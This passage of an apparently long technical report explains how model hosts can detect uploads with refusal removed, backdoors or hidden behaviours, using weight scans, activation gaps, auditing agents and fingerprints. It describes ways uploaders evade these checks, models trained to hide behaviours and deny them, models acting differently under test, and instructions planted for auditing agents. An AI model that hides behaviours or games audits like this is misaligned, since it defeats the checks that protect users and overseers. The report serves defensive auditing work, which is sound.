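| Insurer's fine-tune | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With a threshold of 1, the host would flag the first two uploads and pass the insurer's. If it looked at ρ alone, the second upload would seem average.

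Hurtado tested the method on 94 public checkpoints from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A separate safety classifier had classified 57 of them as uncensored based on their answers. The other 37 were harmless: 26 ordinary fine-tunes, nine merges of several models and two models trained to follow instructions. The AUROC in the table is for all 94 checkpoints. For the other two columns, Hurtado set the threshold using all but one family, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family.

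| Signal | AUROC | Detection in held-out families | False positive rate in held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Share of energy in the top direction | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Sum of the two | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The sum caught 53 of the 57 stripped models with a threshold set on all the families together. The four it missed were ordinary abliterations. It also flagged three of the 26 fine-tunes and two of the nine merges. Merging can evidently produce the same kind of concentrated change as abliteration, so a host whose customers often merge models should expect more false alarms.

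These are better tests than the ones behind most backdoor detectors, because other people made and published the models for their own reasons. But the set is small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 81% to 96% for detection in held-out families and from 3% to 22% for false positives. Hurtado also left out 14 checkpoints that still refused harmful requests. Some may have been failed attempts to remove refusal, which a host would also receive and might well flag.

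### Scanning without a reference

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that can run without any reference. It gives a model 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to build an explosive and how to build a birdhouse. It then measures the distance between the model's activations for the two kinds of request, in units of the typical spread within each kind. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5, gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

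The scanner examines 14 models, and Messenger compared its results with the models' answers to 20 harmful requests. Six of the 14 show its strengths and weaknesses:

| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat version | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| The same, uncensored by further training | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, official chat version | 4.66 | 5% |
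| The same, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, official chat version | 1.39 | 95% |

The scanner easily detected models that never had safety training and models trained on data without refusals, all of which scored below 1.5. It also gave the abliterated Llama a warning. But the abliterated Gemma passed with almost the same score as the official version. Its maker had used a different procedure, also called abliteration, that left harmful and harmless requests just as far apart and only rotated the direction separating them.

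The uncensored version of Llama is harder to detect. Further training had made it comply with nearly every request, but its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in nearly the same direction as before. Messenger scanned the model at many layers and found no sign at any of them that refusal had been removed.

Hurtado's weight signal might do better on models like this. Hurtado fully fine-tuned six Qwen models in ordinary ways, and E₁ stayed high even as they became uncensored. Six models from one family are not much evidence, and Hurtado did not report a separate detection rate for models whose refusal was removed by training.

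Messenger's scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%) when the thresholds for each model came from the other 13. That figure partly reflects how Messenger labelled the models. Two of the four errors were the abliterated Gemma and the uncensored Llama, which the scanner passed. The third was the abliterated Llama, which it rated critical when the label was only a warning, and that is hardly a failure. The fourth was the official Mistral, which it also rated critical. Mistral's answers justified that rating, but a host looking for removed refusals would be wrong to flag the model, because nobody had removed anything. The insurer would get the same alarm for any fine-tune of that model, whatever its training data.

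A single scan is also imprecise. Messenger estimated how much the scores would change with a different selection of request pairs, and the typical 95% interval was 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between the critical and passing thresholds. Across all the models, separation correlated only moderately with how often they complied (−0.55).

Messenger's scanner has a second mode that uses a trusted reference. It fails a model if the separating direction has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the reference's, or if the separation has changed by more than 20%. The abliterated Llama fails both tests, with a similarity of 0.55 and a change of 41%. Messenger also counts the abliterated Gemma as caught, because its similarity drops to 0.70 in some layers. But its average similarity is 0.83 and its separation changed by about 15%, so it should pass under the stated rule.

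Hurtado ran both modes on the larger set of public models. In held-out families, the mode without a reference detected 35% of the stripped models, with a false positive rate of 6%. The mode with a reference detected 42%, with a false positive rate of 20%. Both fall well short of Hurtado's combined score, although Hurtado was testing a competitor.

### Most flags would be wrong

Suppose a host receives 10,000 uploads and 1% of them are stripped. With Hurtado's rates for held-out families, the results would be:

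| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not stripped | 1,089 | 8,811 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,179 | 8,821 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,179 flags would be right, which is 7.6%, because there are 99 harmless uploads for every stripped one.

The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate and the share of uploads with refusal removed, and a host won't know either at first. If the true false positive rate is 3%, the bottom of Hurtado's interval, about 23% of flags would be correct. At 22%, the top of the interval, only 4% would be. If refusal had been removed from 10% of uploads, nearly half of flags would be correct at the original false positive rate.

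Rejecting every flagged upload would turn away about 12 honest customers for each stripped model. But by examining the flagged uploads more closely, 12% of the total, the host would find 90% of the stripped ones. A flagged upload is nearly eight times as likely to be stripped as an average one, while an unflagged upload has about a one in 900 chance of being stripped.

A host could start by sending the flagged models some harmful requests. Messenger's test with 20 requests took two to three minutes per model. At three minutes each, 1,179 models would take one GPU about two and a half days, and all 10,000 would take about three weeks. The better reason to scan the weights first is that each check can catch models the other misses. For example, a model trained to refuse familiar test questions might still show the trace of an edit in its weights. Saving time is a weak reason, because three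 weeks on one GPU is not much for a large host.

A correct flag doesn't prove bad intent either. The insurer might download a stripped model because the official one refuses to write about injuries from an assault. The host could warn the insurer that abliteration changes more than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared official and abliterated versions of two models on 21,600 predictions about whether stocks would rise or fall. Neither official model refused the task. Given identical evidence, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. A model that drafts claims decisions might shift in a similar way.

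### Who chooses the reference?

An uploader who supplies the reference can defeat both of Hurtado's signals. If the reference is a copy of the upload, ΔW is zero and ρ is exactly 1, so the model looks untouched. Hurtado also scored two stripped models against references that were also stripped, and neither was flagged. Their values of ρ were 0.69 and 0.73, whereas a clean reference would have shown a large loss of refusal.

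An honest mistake about which version of a model was modified matters less. Many developers publish both a pretrained version, which only continues text, and a chat version made from it. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained version instead of the chat version. E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77 because the difference included all of the developer's chat training, but the detector still flagged the model.

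The host should therefore obtain the reference itself and check it against a hash signed by the publisher. It can use the uploader's statement about the base model to decide where to look, but if that statement is missing or false, it first has to work out which model the upload came from. Hurtado also suggests running the same audit on the reference, though this has not yet been tested. A model that a customer trained from scratch has no reference, so the host could use only a scan like Messenger's first mode, which caught about a third of the stripped models in Hurtado's test.

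The reference and the upload must also receive identical input. Fafuła found that one abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded all the results from that model and repeated the experiment with the official template. A garbled prompt could shift the activation gap even if the weights were unchanged, so a host should measure both models with the official template.

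### Edits that resemble removal

Strengthening a model's refusals can leave the same trace in the weights as removing them. Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again. The retrained model refused every harmful test request, compared with 12% for a copy without that training, but E₁ was still 1.0. Restricting the weight signal to changes along the refusal direction didn't help, because adding refusal also changes the model along that direction.

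The activation gap should distinguish the two cases, since it grows when refusal gets stronger. But none of Hurtado's 37 harmless models had undergone this kind of training, so the false positive rate of 11% doesn't cover such models. A host with many safety-conscious customers, such as schools or clinics, could see a higher rate. That host could reduce false positives by looking at the two signals separately before contacting anyone, because an upload with a high E₁ and a ρ above 1 has probably become more cautious.

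Some edits produce the weight signal without removing refusal. Hurtado edited a model along a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The weight signal reached its maximum, but ρ stayed at 0.99 and the model gave no unsafe answers. The activation gap again predicted the model's behavior better than the weight signal did.

A model that no longer refuses may still be harmless. Hurtado's first classifier looked for refusals in models' answers. A second judged whether the answers of 59 models were harmful, and the two disagreed about four of the models. Three of these no longer refused but didn't produce anything the second classifier considered harmful, perhaps because they weren't capable enough. Whatever the detector reports, a host has to decide whether it objects to such models.

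An owner with full access to the weights can also train a model to evade both signals while still answering harmful requests, as Hurtado showed with one small model.

### Models that reason before they answer

The activation gap is measured at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often a long one, and may decide only there, after the gap has been measured.

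*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its decision to refuse, using 1,946 prompts and four open models. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each. Answers to the same prompt often differed in whether they refused, but answers that followed the same chain of thought differed much less, so the reasoning influenced the decision.

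Yamaguchi and colleagues examined prompts where the reasoning made the most difference and found that the timing of the decision to refuse or comply varied between models. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the decision, and sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually.

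A host that measures activations only at the end of the prompt can therefore miss a change to how the model reasons. The weight signal doesn't depend on when the model decides whether to refuse, and in Hurtado's test it detected the stripped reasoning models that the activation gap missed. However, Hurtado's labels are less certain for these models because the classifier labeled them using only their answers, not their reasoning.

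Abliteration works less well on reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a single direction made all four models comply more often, but the method was less reliable than on ordinary chat models. It also typically cut their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. People who want a reasoning model with refusal removed may therefore train it further instead, which Messenger's results suggest is harder to detect from activations.

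### Applying the test to adapters

Hurtado and Messenger tested complete checkpoints, where their greatest difficulty was that the uploader could substitute a false reference. The uploader can't do this with an adapter if the host supplies the base model. If the customer uploaded the base model too, the host should first test that model against a reference of its own.

Hosts that accept only adapters still need to test whether refusal has been removed. A rank-one change that removes it fits easily in an adapter, and ordinary adapter training can remove it too.

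The activation gap needs little adjustment. The host measures its base model once, then repeats the measurement with each new adapter attached. Since the base weights, template and requests are the same, any difference comes from the adapter. If a customer wants to use two adapters together, the host can measure the model with both attached. That might catch pairs like Ding's, which were safe separately but not together, though nobody has reported trying it.

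Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that a host could detect adapters that remove refusal. They compared the refusal directions of modified models with those of their base models. The cosine similarity was 0.80 to 0.96 for popular adapters on seven base models, as low as 0.68 for full fine-tunes, and about 0.5 for two models whose safety training had been deliberately broken. Benign adapters therefore seem to disturb refusal less than benign full fine-tunes do, which would make it easier to set a threshold that separates them from adapters that remove refusal. Pruning, which deletes many of a model's weights, also gave low similarities, but it would not cause false alarms here because an adapter leaves the host's base model whole.

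The comparison is only suggestive, because Xu and Sheng measured whether the refusal direction had turned, not how large the gap along it was, and they had only two broken models.

The weight signal is harder to apply to adapters, because their changes are concentrated in a few directions. A rank-1 adapter has an E₁ of 1 whatever its owner trained it to do. At rank 16, E₁ can be as low as 1/16, or 0.06, but only if all 16 directions are equally strong. Training on the insurer's letters might well produce one dominant direction for the firm's tone and several weak ones, which could give an E₁ above 0.9. A host using a threshold set on complete checkpoints might flag the insurer's adapter along with many other legitimate ones. The host would need a separate threshold for each rank, as Lelle did with the size of backdoored adapters.

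The host would also have to examine more of the network, because Hurtado's signal uses only two kinds of matrix in the middle third of the layers. Many adapters don't change those matrices, so ΔW is zero there and E₁ is undefined. A host should calculate E₁ for every matrix the adapter does change, and should not treat an undefined value as a pass.

Because the host has the base model, it could instead measure how much of what the base writes along the refusal direction is cancelled by the adapter. In the small example, abliteration cancels all of it. Hurtado tried a version of this test on complete checkpoints, using several refusal directions. On held-out model families, the average of its detection rate and its pass rate for harmless models was 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the combined score. The test might do relatively better on adapters, since it doesn't penalize a change for being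 concentrated. A host could find out by training a few hundred harmless adapters of different ranks on its most popular base model and counting how many each test flags.

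## What does testing the uploaded model add?

By running an uploaded model, a host can see how it answers, which no measurement of the weights shows directly. Testing is good at exposing models that have stopped refusing harmful requests, but much worse at exposing hidden behaviour, because the best clues about what to test are in the training data, which the host doesn't have.

### A fixed set of prompts

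In the simplest test, the host sends the same harmful and harmless requests to the upload and to a trusted copy of its base model. Comparing the responses shows whether the upload's refusals of harmful requests have weakened, whether it still works, and whether it now refuses ordinary questions.

Twenty harmful requests are enough to detect the crudest cases. In the survey that Messenger cited, the safety-modified models complied with harmful requests 75% of the time and the original models 19%. If a host flags any model that answers 10 or more of the 20 requests, and the answers are independent, it would miss a model with the 75% rate about once in 250 tests and wrongly flag one with the 19% rate about once in 600.

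The same rule would flag every customization of the official Mistral 7B, which answered nearly all of Messenger's requests. The host should therefore count the requests that the base model refuses but the upload answers. The host can decide separately, once for all its customers, whether to serve Mistral at all.

A short test can't measure small changes. The benchmark that Egler and colleagues used has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. If the base model answers 5% of them and the insurer's model answers 8%, chance could easily explain the difference. Each category has only about 30 requests, so a model that refuses every request in a category could still comply with nearly 10% of similar requests.

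The result also depends on the system prompt and template used with each request. In Arditi and colleagues' test, Llama 2's default system prompt hid most of the effect of abliteration, so the host should test with the customer's own template and system prompt, and again with no system prompt.

Skilled attackers can evade a fixed list of tests. On the eight attacks Egler and colleagues studied, the benchmark alone caught 29.4% of the audits of malicious models, even at a 5% false positive rate.

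### An agent that chooses its own questions

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses which prompts to send to another model. Egler and colleagues tested one in October 2025 on customized versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It ended every audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. Its best detection rate, 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, came from audits that included the training data.

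An audit that used only the training data and questions to the models took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Egler and colleagues ran ten such audits of each model and gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further. This caught 49.4% of the malicious models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

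A host can't expect these results for an import, because the agent that produced them always had the training data. When it could only ask the model questions, it caught only 6.9% of malicious audits, even at a false positive rate of 5%. Egler and colleagues did not test an agent with both its own questions and the benchmark but no training data, which is what an importing host could use.

In one of the cipher attacks, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model could not understand the question, but the customized one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. Without the examples, which the host of an uploaded model doesn't have, the agent would have had no reason to try that cipher rather than any other.

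A different experiment gives more hope for audits without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that each gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, for 56 models in total, and also trained the models not to admit to it. An agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

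| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote openings for replies, which the audited model had to continue | 51.6% |
| A second model that set up conversations in which the audited model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote passages of plain text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

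The three best methods need control over how the model receives its input. A host has that control, so it can test a model in ways that an ordinary chat user can't.

These methods can also recover some of the information the host lacks without the training data. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the audited model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With this method, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the two versions that were trained less strongly not to confess.

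A host would probably have lower success rates than these. Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it, so the experiment could not measure a false positive rate. A host's agent would have to decide whether the insurer's harmless adapter was hiding anything. The average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2% for the hardest group of models.

False alarms are a problem for auditing agents. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong auditor can get a harmful answer even from a harmless model. The host can reduce false alarms by giving the base model the same conversation and counting a harmful answer only if the base model refuses.

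The host should also treat an upload's replies as untrusted input. Egler and colleagues warn that a dataset could contain instructions for the auditing agent to ignore any problems. An uploaded model could write similar instructions in its replies, so the host should keep the full conversations along with the agent's verdict, so that a person can check them.

### Reading activations for clues

A host can also look for clues inside a running text model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activations:

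δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

Here h is the list of activations in a middle layer at one of the first few tokens. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still indicated its subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words that best matched δ included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Adding δ to the model's activations as it wrote also made its answers resemble the training data.

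An agent with this information tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It identified the broad aim of 91% of them with five questions per model. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions. This is the closest a host can get to reading the missing dataset. If δ for the insurer's adapter pointed to explosives, the host would know to ask about them.

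The method mainly reveals the topic of the training, which may be harmless. Six of the models had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and the agent recognized a problem in only three of them before asking any questions.

The signal also depends on narrow training data. It mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed in enough unrelated text, and general chat training left little or no trace. The insurer's 12,000 claims letters would probably leave a clear signal, but one from more varied customer data could be much harder to read. Sheshadri and colleagues tested other ways of reading activations, and the best prompting methods beat all of them.

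### When generating test output is a crime

Hosts of image models can't test for CSAM by prompting a model to generate it. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the United States and several other jurisdictions ban both generating CSAM and attempting to, whatever the person's intent. A safety team could therefore break the law by entering a test prompt, even if the model produced nothing illegal.

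The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers the model itself, making it an offence to possess or supply something made or adapted to create such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official online text lists these provisions as not yet in force. An online service that stores a customer's file is protected if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This protection is for storage, so a host that also runs the model for customers might need another defence.

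The Act has a defence for acts meant to prevent or detect crime, which might allow a host to keep a suspect adapter long enough to scan it. But this defence applies only to the new offence, so it would not cover making test images, which is a crime under other laws.

In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), the responsible UK Home Office minister, announced amendments that would let some organizations test models for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would authorize particular testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity. A host without authorization would still need a test that produces no images.

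### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, published such a test in April 2026. An image model of the kind they studied starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Their method, Gaussian probing, gives the model noise without a text prompt and records the activations in a chosen layer at each step. It never turns the result into a picture. For an adapter Δ, the host averages the activations H over T steps and m samples of noise:

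Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ; noise j)

A classifier then learns which averages are typical of harmful adapters. Random noise isn't tied to any subject, so the result should depend on how the adapter changes the model rather than on which questions a tester thought to ask.

In a controlled study of three image models, researchers trained 1,000 adapters per model on ordinary pictures and another 1,000 per model on adult pornography. They varied the rank, the learning rate and the amount of data so that a classifier could not rely on them. They tested on adapters made from picture collections that were not used to train the classifier. Gaussian probing did well, but a classifier that used a compressed copy of the weights did better on two of the three models.

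The researchers suspected that the weight classifier had learned to recognize particular picture collections, so they trained classifiers to distinguish adapters made from two ordinary collections, or from two pornographic ones. On the same two models, classifiers using the weights could often identify which collection an adapter came from, while those using Gaussian probing did little better than guessing. Gaussian probing could still distinguish pornographic adapters from ordinary ones, so it seems to have responded more to the kind of content than to the particular collection.

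This difference mattered on real uploads. The researchers collected more than 1,000 adapters for the image model SDXL from CivitAI. The pornographic ones typically had a higher rank (64 compared with 32) and were trained at a higher learning rate. A classifier given only the size of each layer's change did about as well as one given the compressed weights. When the researchers scaled every layer's change to the same size, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for compressed weights but rose from 0.924 to 0.943 for Gaussian probing.

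They then tested 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Authorized organizations held these adapters throughout. Gaussian probing identified every one. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters, and its highest error rate for any group was about 4%. Some of the pornographic adapters it flagged may have had CSAM in their training data, so some of these flags may be correct.

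Perfect detection on so few CSAM adapters is weak evidence of a low miss rate. With no misses among 18 adapters, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, and with none among 74, it could be as high as 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues also caution against expecting near-perfect detection in deployment.

Running the model may not add much when identifying an image adapter's subject. Gaussian probing, a noise-based method that runs the model, did only about as well as the weight detector from Africa and colleagues. But Africa and colleagues tested their detector only on harmless substitutes, so the evidence on actual CSAM adapters comes from Gaussian probing.

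A host could not lawfully train its own CSAM classifier, because training requires labelled CSAM adapters. It would have to obtain a trained one from an authorized organization. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect that some organizations may deploy the method with Thorn.

Nobody has shown that Gaussian probing works on language models. Image models normally start from random noise, but it would not be a natural input for a language model, which starts from text. The random web texts that Minder and colleagues used are the closest equivalent.

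### What prompt tests miss

A fixed list of questions covers only the topics its writers thought of. A list about weapons and malware would not reveal that the insurer's model now recommends rejecting more claims from older customers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic ways of finding unexpected differences between two models. The simpler kind uses a language model to describe how the two models' answers differ, and an improved version did about as well as a method that analyses activations. A host could run this improved version on ordinary prompts. Most of the differences it found would be ones the customer wanted, such as a politer tone, so someone would still have to decide which matter.

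Hidden triggers are harder to find. A trigger made of two words from a list of 10,000 could be any of 100 million phrases, and trying them all at one per second would take more than three years. Similar phrases sometimes set off the same backdoor, as in Lelle's probes, but a host can't count on this. Methods that make the model write user messages are more promising, because the model may generate the trigger.

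A model may also behave differently during a test. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models inserted hidden messages only into output that it treated as training data for other models. They also cite earlier work in which auditors who could only query models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. An uploader can cause a similar problem with a less sophisticated model by training it to refuse the questions in a well-known benchmark.

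A host can make its tests harder to recognize by keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly, sending them through the same software as customer requests, and making them look like the customer's ordinary work. For the insurer, it might put a harmful request inside a claims letter. This would help against a model that has learned a public benchmark, but not against one that produces harmful output only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The host's next chance to catch that behaviour is monitoring after deployment.

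### A staged intake process

A host can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest. The table shows one way to do this for text models. Each stage produces a different kind of evidence, which justifies different decisions.

| Stage | What the host does | What the result can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| File check | Checks the format, array sizes and base model, and records a content hash | Refusing a broken or unsafe file, or asking for missing information | Any judgement about behaviour |
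| Weight scan | Looks for signs of removed refusals or a backdoor | Choosing which uploads get longer tests | Approving or refusing an upload |
| Short test | Compares the answers of the upload and its base model | Approving an exact revision for private use, or holding it for review | Promising that nothing is hidden, or closing an account |
| Human review | Reads the evidence and asks the customer for an explanation | Approving, restricting or refusing the upload, or acting on the account | Claiming certainty about untested behaviour |

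The file check can be strict because its rules are clear and an honest customer can usually fix a file that fails. If the customer names the wrong base model, the host should stop there, since the later comparisons would be meaningless.

The short test is cheap enough to run on every upload, so the host should not use the weight scan to decide which uploads skip it. The scan is more useful for choosing which uploads an agent should audit. At Egler and colleagues' price of $1 per audit, auditing the 1,179 uploads that Hurtado's method would flag among 10,000 would cost about $1,200, compared with $10,000 for all of them. The real cost could differ because that price was for audits with access to the training data. The host should also audit a random sample of the unflagged uploads, which would add to the cost.

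After the short test, the host can approve most uploads automatically. If an upload answers many requests that its base model refuses, a person should review it before it is approved. The host can show the customer one or two of the bad answers, which may be enough for the customer to fix its training data. The host should not share the whole test, because someone could then train a model to pass it.

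The host needs a reviewer because the same answers can have different explanations. A security company may want a model that discusses malware, and Ayala's organization needed violent text to build a classifier. The reviewer could approve such a model for the customer's own staff but keep it out of the public catalogue. If a customer gives no credible reason for importing a safety-stripped model, the reviewer has grounds to refuse it. Closing the account needs stronger evidence, such as a false statement about the model or signs of harmful use, because a careless customer could have uploaded the same file.

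The host should audit a model for longer if the customer wants to publish it, even if its weights look normal, because a backdoor could harm everyone who deploys the model. The host should also repeat the automatic stages for every new revision. Repeating them for the insurer's weekly update might take a few minutes.

Image adapters that might produce CSAM need a different process. The host should scan the weights, or use Gaussian probing, before anyone generates an image. It should keep a flagged adapter out of service, and its reviewers must not generate images to test it. They can examine the uploader's description and account history, then pass the case to an organization with legal authority to investigate. A flag is not proof, but in the UK it might give the host "cause to suspect", which would defeat one of the new Act's defences. The host should therefore agree with its lawyers in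 advance how long it may keep a flagged adapter and whom it must tell.

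## Can known safety-stripped models be blocked by fingerprint?

A host that compares each upload with a list of known weight changes can recognize a known safety-stripped model, even if someone has renamed it, repackaged it or weakened the change that removed its refusals. The list would stop people who download a stripped model and upload it again, but it would miss people who remove the refusals themselves, because each removal tends to change the weights differently. It would also need constant updating, since hundreds of new stripped models appear every month.

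| Match | What the host compares | What a match shows | Can it support a blocklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The exact bytes | The upload is a copy of a known file | Yes, for exact copies |
| Lineage fingerprint | Features that survive further training | The upload descends from a known base model | No |
| Edit fingerprint | ΔW, the upload's change to its base model | The upload contains a known safety-removing change | Yes |

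A host can't block stripped models by lineage alone, because harmless derivatives of the same base model would match too. If the insurer's model and a stripped model both started from Llama 3.1 8B, a lineage rule that blocked one would block the other. The host still needs to know a model's lineage to match edits, because calculating ΔW requires the right base model.

### Exact copies

A hash match is quick and practically never wrong, but repackaging a model prevents one. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a comparison by Abliterlitics, an open-source project that analyses stripped models, covers twelve altered versions of one Google model. One version is split across five files, while the others use a single file. Another stores the same array twice, which adds 1.88 GB but doesn't affect the model's answers. Changes like these alter a file's hash but not the model. A host can avoid this problem by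 hashing each array of weights separately.

Compression is harder to handle. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, which slightly changes nearly every weight. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by an AI security company, counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies. Hashes of the originals would miss all the compressed copies. Together AI and AWS require safetensors files, so they would reject some of the copies, but a customer could convert a rejected copy to safetensors, and the new file would have a new hash.

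### Finding the family

Lineage fingerprints use features that customizing a model rarely disturbs. HuRef compares products of certain weight matrices. As with an adapter's B and A, the product stays the same if someone rescales one matrix and compensates in the other. REEF instead runs the same texts through both models and compares their activations. It gives a high score if texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other, so the two models don't need layers of the same width.

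Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, describe a statistical test for whether two models share an ancestor. Each layer's feed-forward block has thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the seventh unit in one model should not resemble the seventh unit in another unless the models are related. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both. With only ten units, the order would match perfectly in two unrelated models about once in 3.6 million tries.

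Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the derivative had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its parent, over a third of the parent's original training. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B. It found no link between two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. Code Llama's predictions were further from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions were.

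Reordering a model's hidden units defeats the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a version that compares the order in two matrices at once. Anyone who reorders one matrix must reorder the other the same way to keep the model working, so the two still agree. This version still found the relationship after the researchers replaced a feed-forward block and trained the new one from scratch. They also describe ways of disguising a model that fool HuRef but not their own test.

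Xu and Sheng used the refusal direction as a lineage fingerprint and matched 76 derivatives to the correct base family out of six. In a smaller comparison with 48 derivatives, HuRef and REEF also matched every derivative correctly. The table gives the cosine similarity between derivatives and their base models.

| What someone did to the base model | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|
| Quantized it | 0.97–0.99 |
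| Added an adapter | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuned all the weights | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merged it with other models | 0.67–0.79 |
| Removed its refusals (two models) | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Nothing; the two models are unrelated | About 0 |

Xu and Sheng suggest treating the low scores in the fifth row as a sign of tampering, but a score near 0.5 doesn't prove it. Compared with a compressed copy of the official Llama 3.1 8B, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.57 and a pruned version scored 0.30. The two safety-stripped models were edits of Llama 3, but the only 8B Llama among the listed base models is Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared the stripped models with Llama 3.1, some of the drop may come from the difference between the two releases.

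Most of these derivatives were popular public models whose makers had no reason to hide the models' origins. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested REEF on more heavily altered models. REEF's scores stayed relatively high after quantization but varied considerably among models that researchers had pruned from Llama 2 7B and, in some cases, trained further.

### Choosing the reference without the uploader's word

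A host can use these methods to choose its trusted reference, regardless of which base model the uploader names. It first needs its own library of official releases, downloaded from their publishers.

A host can often identify the exact official release a model was made from by hashing each array, because abliteration tends to leave many arrays unchanged. Abliterlitics examined ten abliterated versions of Gemma 4 12B, nine of which had changed fewer than half of the model's 666 arrays. One had changed only 12, and a host could identify the release from the 654 that were still identical to the official ones.

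If no arrays match, perhaps because the customer has fine-tuned or compressed the whole model, the host can run a lineage test against one model from each family. Zhu and colleagues' test would link the upload to its parent and also to the parent's other descendants, so it would identify the family but might not identify the release the customer used. The host can then subtract each official release in the family from the upload, and the right one should usually leave the smallest difference. If the customer has reordered the hidden units, the host can use the test's pairing to restore their order before subtracting.

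Some uploads will match no family. Xu and Sheng suggest treating a model as unknown if its similarity to every family is below 0.2. The pruned Llama scored only a little above that, so a host using only their method might label a heavily altered derivative as unknown. A second lineage method would reduce this risk.

### Matching a known change

Once the host has ΔW, it can compare it with the changes on the list. Write D for a listed change and X for the change in the upload. To compare them, the host multiplies each entry of D by the matching entry of X, adds up the results to get ⟨D, X⟩, and divides by the two sizes:

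cosine = ⟨D, X⟩ / (‖D‖ × ‖X‖)

The abliteration example used earlier turned [[2, 1], [0, 3]] into [[0, 0], [0, 3]], so D = [[−2, −1], [0, 0]], with a size of 2.24. Applying this edit at half strength gives X = [[−1, −0.5], [0, 0]], with a size of 1.12. ⟨D, X⟩ = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and 2.24 × 1.12 is also 2.5, so the cosine is 1 and the weakened edit still matches the fingerprint.

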